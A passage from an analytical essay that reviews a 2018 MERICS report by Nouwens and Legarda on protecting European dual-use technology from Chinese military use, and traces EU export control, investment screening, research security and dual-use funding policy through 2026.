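Nouwens and Legarda think that European law largely allowed this, but their explanation is confused. They write that the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on arms exports "predates the Maastricht Treaty" and is therefore a political decision, not a law. The Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and its common foreign policy, took effect in November 1993, more than four years before the Code. The Code was indeed only a political agreement, but the reason is that the governments chose to make it one.

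The Code was also out of date by 2018, so it was wrong to present it as the rule in force. In December 2008 the Council of the European Union had replaced it with *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), which set common rules that governments must apply when they decide on arms exports. A legal commentary from the University of Liège (2022) describes the Common Position as legally binding on member states, with some reservations about its force. It did not guarantee uniform practice, because each government still makes its own licensing decisions and EU courts have very little power over foreign policy.

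The arms embargo on China is a separate measure, and Nouwens and Legarda seem to have confused the two. European leaders declared the embargo in June 1989, after the Chinese army's killings around Tiananmen Square, so it does predate Maastricht. Bräuner and colleagues write that it lacks a clear legal basis. In practice it has been a political barrier to selling China complete weapon systems, while exports of components and dual-use goods have continued. Each government interpreted it in its own way. France had a reputation for approving more exports than Britain, and Germany for being more cautious.

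The confusion matters because of Regulation 428/2009, the EU law on dual-use exports at the time. Items on its control list, Annex I, needed a licence to leave the EU whatever their destination. Article 4 extended this to unlisted items in special cases, such as when an item might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It also covered items bound for a country under an arms embargo if the authorities had told the exporter that they were or might be meant for a military end-use, such as incorporation into a weapon. Nouwens and Legarda describe Article 4 as requiring a licence for "every dual-use export" to an embargoed country, which makes it sound much broader than it was.

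The 1989 declaration did not trigger this clause, which covered only embargoes imposed by the United Nations Security Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or a formal act of the EU Council. Such an act was at first a common position or a joint action. After the Lisbon Treaty, new embargoes took the form of Council decisions, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1232/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) explains.

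At least on the wording of the regulation, the embargo clause did not apply to China. This was due to the form of the 1989 declaration, not the status of the Code. It left a serious gap. Unless a national rule prevented it, a company could sell a Chinese shipyard an unlisted civilian engine without a licence, even if the engine was going into a frigate. The Common Position did not close the gap, since it covers only military equipment and listed dual-use goods. Nouwens and Legarda add that governments reported only the licences they refused, so the EU had no clear view of what they approved.

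### Is the research channel still open?

Joint research has continued on a large scale, and it is easier for outsiders to measure than espionage because scientists publish their results along with their names and employers. *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades* (NL Times, 2022) reports that a group of European journalists searched 350,000 scientific publications and found 2,994 studies since 2000 that European universities had carried out with Chinese military universities. British universities took part in 1,389 of these studies. The National University of Defense Technology, which answers directly to China's military leadership, was the partner in 2,210.

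MERICS (2023) examined joint European–Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022. According to Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses*, around half of them, more than 16,000, had co-authors at institutions that the Chinese military controls or has close ties with. Only 87 were with the PLA itself. The 16,000 include papers with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that supply the armed forces with research and staff but also teach civilian engineers.

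None of these counts is evidence that a paper improved a weapon. The PLA can read a published paper whether or not a European helped to write it. By working with Europeans, though, a visiting researcher also learns how a laboratory runs its experiments and which approaches have failed. That experience is valuable, but nobody has measured it. European researchers would probably lose something too if the cooperation ended, since MERICS describes China as a "powerhouse of AI innovation".

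Later studies still find many links. Datenna (2024), a Dutch company that sells data on Chinese organisations, mapped 379 partnerships involving 20 leading Chinese universities, including the Seven Sons. In Britain, Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) identified joint publications with more than 50 PLA-affiliated institutes and found that British safeguards still relied largely on voluntary compliance. Both firms sell the kind of screening these findings encourage, but other researchers can check the publications.

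The Dutch defence ministry commissioned a report on the risk, *Protecting European AI-Related Innovations* (2025), from Datenna and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. In it, Romansky, Teer and Plantenga write that there is "sparse understanding" of the core technologies behind China's AI-driven military modernisation. This makes it hard for a university to know which projects to refuse.

Checking the partner's name is less useful than it used to be. *Europe's research dilemma* (Junusova and Hmaidi, 2026) reports that most Chinese research organisations now have ties to the military or the state security services, and that a growing number conceal them. A blacklist would then either miss the institutions that hide their ties or rule out nearly every institution. In February 2026, the EU excluded Chinese organisations from direct funding under its main research programme, but projects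 can continue with Chinese money.

Junusova and Hmaidi use Earth observation satellites to show how hard the choice can be. Climate scientists need the satellites to find emission sources and monitor permafrost, and China has become a more important partner as the United States withdraws from this research. But the same images show the movements of ships and vehicles, and the PLA uses data from China's civilian satellites. Junusova and Hmaidi therefore want universities to examine what each project's technology could do as well as who is taking part, and they admit that this will be expensive when university budgets are already tight.

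## The recommendations, their reception and European policy since

Nouwens and Legarda end their report with seven recommendations. Four would protect European technology:

- Stronger investment screening at EU level. Under the system that negotiators had just agreed, a government could ignore the findings of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which Nouwens and Legarda call "deeply problematic". If the whole EU could not agree on something stricter, a group of willing states should align their own screening and let others join later, with EU research money as an incentive.
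- Tighter export controls. The EU and its governments should publicly block exports that would serve China's military modernisation. They should coordinate with countries such as the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which would require a shared definition of "dual-use".
- Better cyber defence, through norms, training and cooperation between governments and companies, and through a clearer picture of who in China is responsible for the hacking.
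- Research cooperation with defined no-go areas. Joint work and foreign students would remain welcome, but the EU should decide which fields are too sensitive, and agreements with Chinese partners should settle how to share data and who owns the patents.

The other three would promote new technology:

- A strategic assessment, led by the EU, of the technologies that Europe's economies and armed forces will need, ending in a common plan.
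- EU funding for dual-use research. The existing funds were often slow, and none was specific to dual-use technology. Nouwens and Legarda also suggest tax breaks and large government-led projects like Apollo.
- High-tech education from secondary school onwards, with apprenticeships and an exchange scheme between research centres in the EU and in like-minded countries.

Nouwens and Legarda write that this is "neither a technological race nor a zero-sum game", and that Europe should keep working with China on climate change, space exploration and the ageing workforce wherever no security interest is at stake. They advise against copying the Chinese system, which would not suit a union that divides power between Brussels and the national capitals. Instead, they offer Airbus, Galileo and the European Space Agency as models. ESA is an odd choice, since its slowness led Anton Zeilinger to take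 his quantum satellite project to China.

None of the seven recommendations has a budget, a deadline or a list of technologies. Nouwens and Legarda leave the EU to name the no-go areas, which is probably the hardest part. Their advice is so general that it is hard to say whether any of the later laws that resemble it fulfils it.

### Little public reaction

The MERICS announcement of Nouwens and Legarda's report mostly repeats the report's summary. No independent review or press debate has been found, nor has any scholarly article, parliamentary paper or think-tank study that clearly relies on the report. Citations may well exist, but they are not prominent.

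Officials may still have read the report, but the dates make it hard to credit it with the laws that followed. Negotiators had agreed on the outline of the first screening regulation before the report appeared, the EU was already negotiating new export rules, and the European Defence Fund dated from 2017. In *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024) offer a broader explanation, treating the bans and export controls that Western states adopted between 2017 and 2023 as a gradual response to a perceived Chinese threat, in line with American recommendations. If they are right, European policy would have moved in much the same direction without any particular report.

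### Compulsory screening, national decisions

The first screening regulation entered into force in April 2019 and became fully operational in October 2020, according to the National Law Review's *Harmonised, Not Uniform* (2026). It was the information-sharing framework agreed in November 2018 and did not require member states to screen investments. Most did so anyway, so Nouwens and Legarda's fallback, a group of willing states, was hardly needed. The number of national systems grew from 12 in 2018 to 26 by about the end of 2025, and Cyprus, the only one of the 27 members without a system, was about to introduce one, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

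The regulation also did not cover takeovers by EU-registered companies, even those controlled by foreign investors. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this loophole in 2023, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) explains.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) closes the loophole and requires every member state to screen foreign investments. The European Parliament adopted it by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions, according to its summary, *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026). From January 17, 2028, a foreign investor will need approval before taking control of a company that makes listed dual-use or military goods, or that works on semiconductors, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI. The AI category covers only general-purpose models that are suited to defence or space, or that the EU's AI Act classes as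 a systemic risk. Since nearly every member state already had a screening law, the new duty matters mainly because it sets a minimum scope and stops a future government from abolishing its system.

The regulation's list of technologies does not include robotics, although the sale of Kuka did much to start the debate. A robot maker falls under the EU minimum only if it also fits another category, such as listed dual-use goods. The regulation also does not require advance approval for new factories, which are now the main form of Chinese investment. Governments may add robotics and new factories to their national rules.

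Arcesati (2026) writes in *EU*, a chapter of the think-tank report *Fragmented Europe*, that Brussels and some national governments are now considering conditions for Chinese battery makers that build factories in Europe, possibly including technology transfer. A transfer requirement would be close to China's own joint-venture rules, which Nouwens and Legarda did not want Europe to copy. It also may not work, because in July 2025 Beijing added advanced battery technologies to its list of technologies that need an export licence.

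The Commission can still only give an opinion on a deal, the limitation that troubled Nouwens and Legarda most. The government concerned must give that opinion "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it may still approve the deal. Parliament wanted the Commission to decide cases that affect more than one country, but the Council, which represents the governments, refused.

The EU treaties support the governments' position, since they make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments also run the intelligence services and answer to voters if something goes wrong. But a company in one country may supply the defence industry of another, which has no vote on whether the company is sold. Wolters Kluwer attributes the dispute to the EU never having agreed on what a common security interest is, which leaves no way to tell when a national risk becomes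 a European one.

Another objection is that screening drives investors away. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replies in the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) that the law "preserves the EU's openness to foreign investment". The law limits the first review to 45 days but sets no deadline for the in-depth investigation that may follow, and governments must be able to reopen some deals years after completion.

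China can also retaliate. After the Dutch government used emergency powers in autumn 2025 to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, Beijing blocked shipments from Nexperia's plants in China. Nexperia had been sending 70 to 80% of its wafers there for processing, and carmakers had to cut or suspend production, as Arcesati recounts. The case shows how disruptive it can be to intervene in a company that already has a Chinese owner, so it supports screening before a sale more than it counts against screening.

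### Export controls

The EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021 after five years of difficult negotiations, according to *The power of control*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Nouwens and Legarda had complained that the EU's list of controlled items was out of date. The Commission has since amended the list six times, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

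In its boldest update, in September 2025, the Commission added technologies without waiting for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, as Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports. Governments had usually agreed on new controls in this international forum, but Russia, a member, kept vetoing additions.

The regulation also lets countries require a licence for an extra item that another country has put on its national list, once the Commission has published the entry. This arrangement resembles the group of willing states that Nouwens and Legarda proposed for investment, though no country has to take part. The latest compilation of national lists came out in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

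The 2018 report's complaint that governments reported only the licences they refused is also partly out of date. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) puts authorised dual-use exports at €77.6 billion in 2024, with 487 refusals. China was the largest destination, with 25% of the value. That figure gives a rough idea of how much trade a general ban would put at risk, but it does not measure any benefit to the PLA, because governments permitted these exports and many of the goods must have gone to civilian users.

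National authorities still decide on each licence. Bromley, Béraud-Sudreau and Maletta write that member states "strongly oppose" any radical change that would limit their final say, and suggest an EU forum where governments could settle sensitive questions without giving up that power. MERICS's *Export controls and the US-China tech war* goes a little further and proposes that governments consider a broader mandate for the Commission. In Belgium, control is partly regional, and a list of extra controls from the European Commission (2026) cites one decree for Flanders and another for Wallonia.

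The best-known European restriction on technology for China came from a single country, the Netherlands, which announced controls on chipmaking tools in June 2023. The controls affected ASML. Critics saw them as a concession to Washington. MERICS grants that the US may have applied pressure, but asks whether the Dutch simply believed the intelligence they were shown.

Export controls can lose companies sales, which foreign competitors may make instead. Nouwens and Legarda mention that Australian companies objected to stricter licensing for this reason, but they do not estimate the cost to European companies. The obvious answer is to coordinate controls with other supplier countries, but that depends on their cooperation. In June 2026 Arcesati wrote that tighter European controls might seem ill-timed while Washington was making concessions to Beijing on technology.

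In 2026 the Commission began to evaluate the regulation. Its questions include whether the rules burden legitimate trade and whether they have encouraged international research, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* (2026). The public had until October 15 to respond, as MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) notes.

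### Cyber defence and research security

EU cybersecurity law has expanded considerably since 2018. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for operators of important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets them for makers of digital products. Arcesati explains that these laws let governments consider a supplier's political ties as well as its technical quality, but that some governments avoid singling out Chinese companies for fear of damaging relations with Beijing.

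Solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, are an example. More than 80% of Europe's come from China, and their makers need remote access to maintain them. Lithuania has restricted Chinese inverters, but they remain widely available elsewhere in the EU. A proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would allow the Commission itself to restrict such products, giving it more power than it has over investment or exports. The proposal addresses the risk of sabotage through equipment that Europe has bought, whereas the 2018 report focused mainly on the theft of secrets.

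The EU's measures on research have mostly been advisory. In May 2024 the Council adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security, which refers universities to existing tools, including export controls. Héau (2025) warns that universities already find export controls difficult to apply and that further security requirements could make this worse.

Part of the difficulty is an exemption for "basic scientific research", meaning work without a specific practical aim. Official guidance suggests judging this on a nine-step scale of technological maturity, with research at the first two steps usually exempt. Researchers must therefore judge how close an idea is to becoming a product, often before they or anyone else can identify the product.

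The firmest limit is the exclusion of Chinese organisations from much of the EU's research funding. That exclusion is based on where a partner comes from, whereas Nouwens and Legarda wanted the EU to decide field by field. The screening regulation singles out chips, quantum technology and AI, but only for company purchases, not joint research.

### Public money for dual-use research

The EU does not have the common plan that Nouwens and Legarda wanted, one based on what its economies and armed forces will need. Its economic security strategy of 2023 and a follow-up of December 2025 deal mainly with risks such as fragile supply chains and leaks of technology. MERICS argues that the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which already has experts on China and export controls, needs more resources and a mandate to monitor Chinese technology. Such monitoring would still provide more information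 about China's plans than about Europe's own. No single EU measure corresponds to the recommendation on education, because education remains mainly a national responsibility.

The EU has moved furthest on funding. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021–27, funds only civilian work, while the European Defence Fund supports military projects. In 2026 SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described how the EU is relaxing this separation. A regulation of December 2025 allows the EIC Accelerator, a fund for young technology companies, to support military and dual-use start-ups. It also makes dual-use work an explicit aim of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds supercomputing, AI, cyber security and semiconductors. The biggest change would come from a Commission proposal of July 2025 to let the next Horizon programme, for 2028–34, "support dual-use actions".

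This is close to what Nouwens and Legarda recommended, although the EU is opening up civilian programmes instead of creating a dedicated fund. China is only part of the reason for this change. SIPRI names European rearmament as a main driver and Ukraine's use of civilian technology in drone warfare as an important influence.

Supporters can point to the American chip industry. According to *Security and competitiveness* (2025), from the EU's security institute (EUISS), the United States gained a lead in the early Cold War and still has it in chip design. But EUISS also credits plentiful risk capital and the ability to attract foreign talent, neither of which a research grant provides.

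Some scientists object on principle. The 1954 convention that set up CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, rules out work for military requirements, and most German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. In March 2026 a Bavarian court found that the state could not force universities to work with the armed forces but could forbid civil clauses. Other critics fear that civilian science will lose money, or doubt that one project can serve both civilian and military customers, who develop and buy technology so differently.

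*Dual use by design* research takes both civilian and military uses into account from the start. An expert report for the Commission, *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, calls this approach vital to Europe's security and prosperity. To address ethical objections, it proposes ethics and safety committees in research institutions, clear systems for reporting incidents, and the principle "as open as possible, as secure as necessary". Few people would disagree with the principle, but it gives laboratories no criteria for deciding which visitors to turn away.

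SIPRI's main concern is that funding such research makes it harder to control. More universities and small companies will hold knowledge that foreign armed forces want, so it can leak from more places. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *The Militarization of Technology*, make a similar point about the growing range of companies and institutes involved in military production. SIPRI is particularly worried about spin-off companies, because they are numerous and licensing authorities have trouble finding them. Early-stage research is also hard to control, because a project may be aimed at a military use while it still counts as exempt basic science.

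Nouwens and Legarda wanted Europe to agree with its allies on a definition of "dual-use", but the EU itself now uses the term in two senses. A project that counts as "dual-use" in a call for funding does not automatically come under the export controls on "dual-use" items.

Nouwens and Legarda present protection and promotion as two halves of one policy. SIPRI's analysis suggests that promotion makes protection more difficult, though not impossible. It proposes that funding agencies ask about export controls in their application forms and, where relevant, fund only organisations that have an internal system for complying with them. A large university could probably manage this, but a start-up with five employees would face more paperwork and a longer wait for the money. Nouwens and Legarda had already complained in 2018 that European funding procedures were slow.
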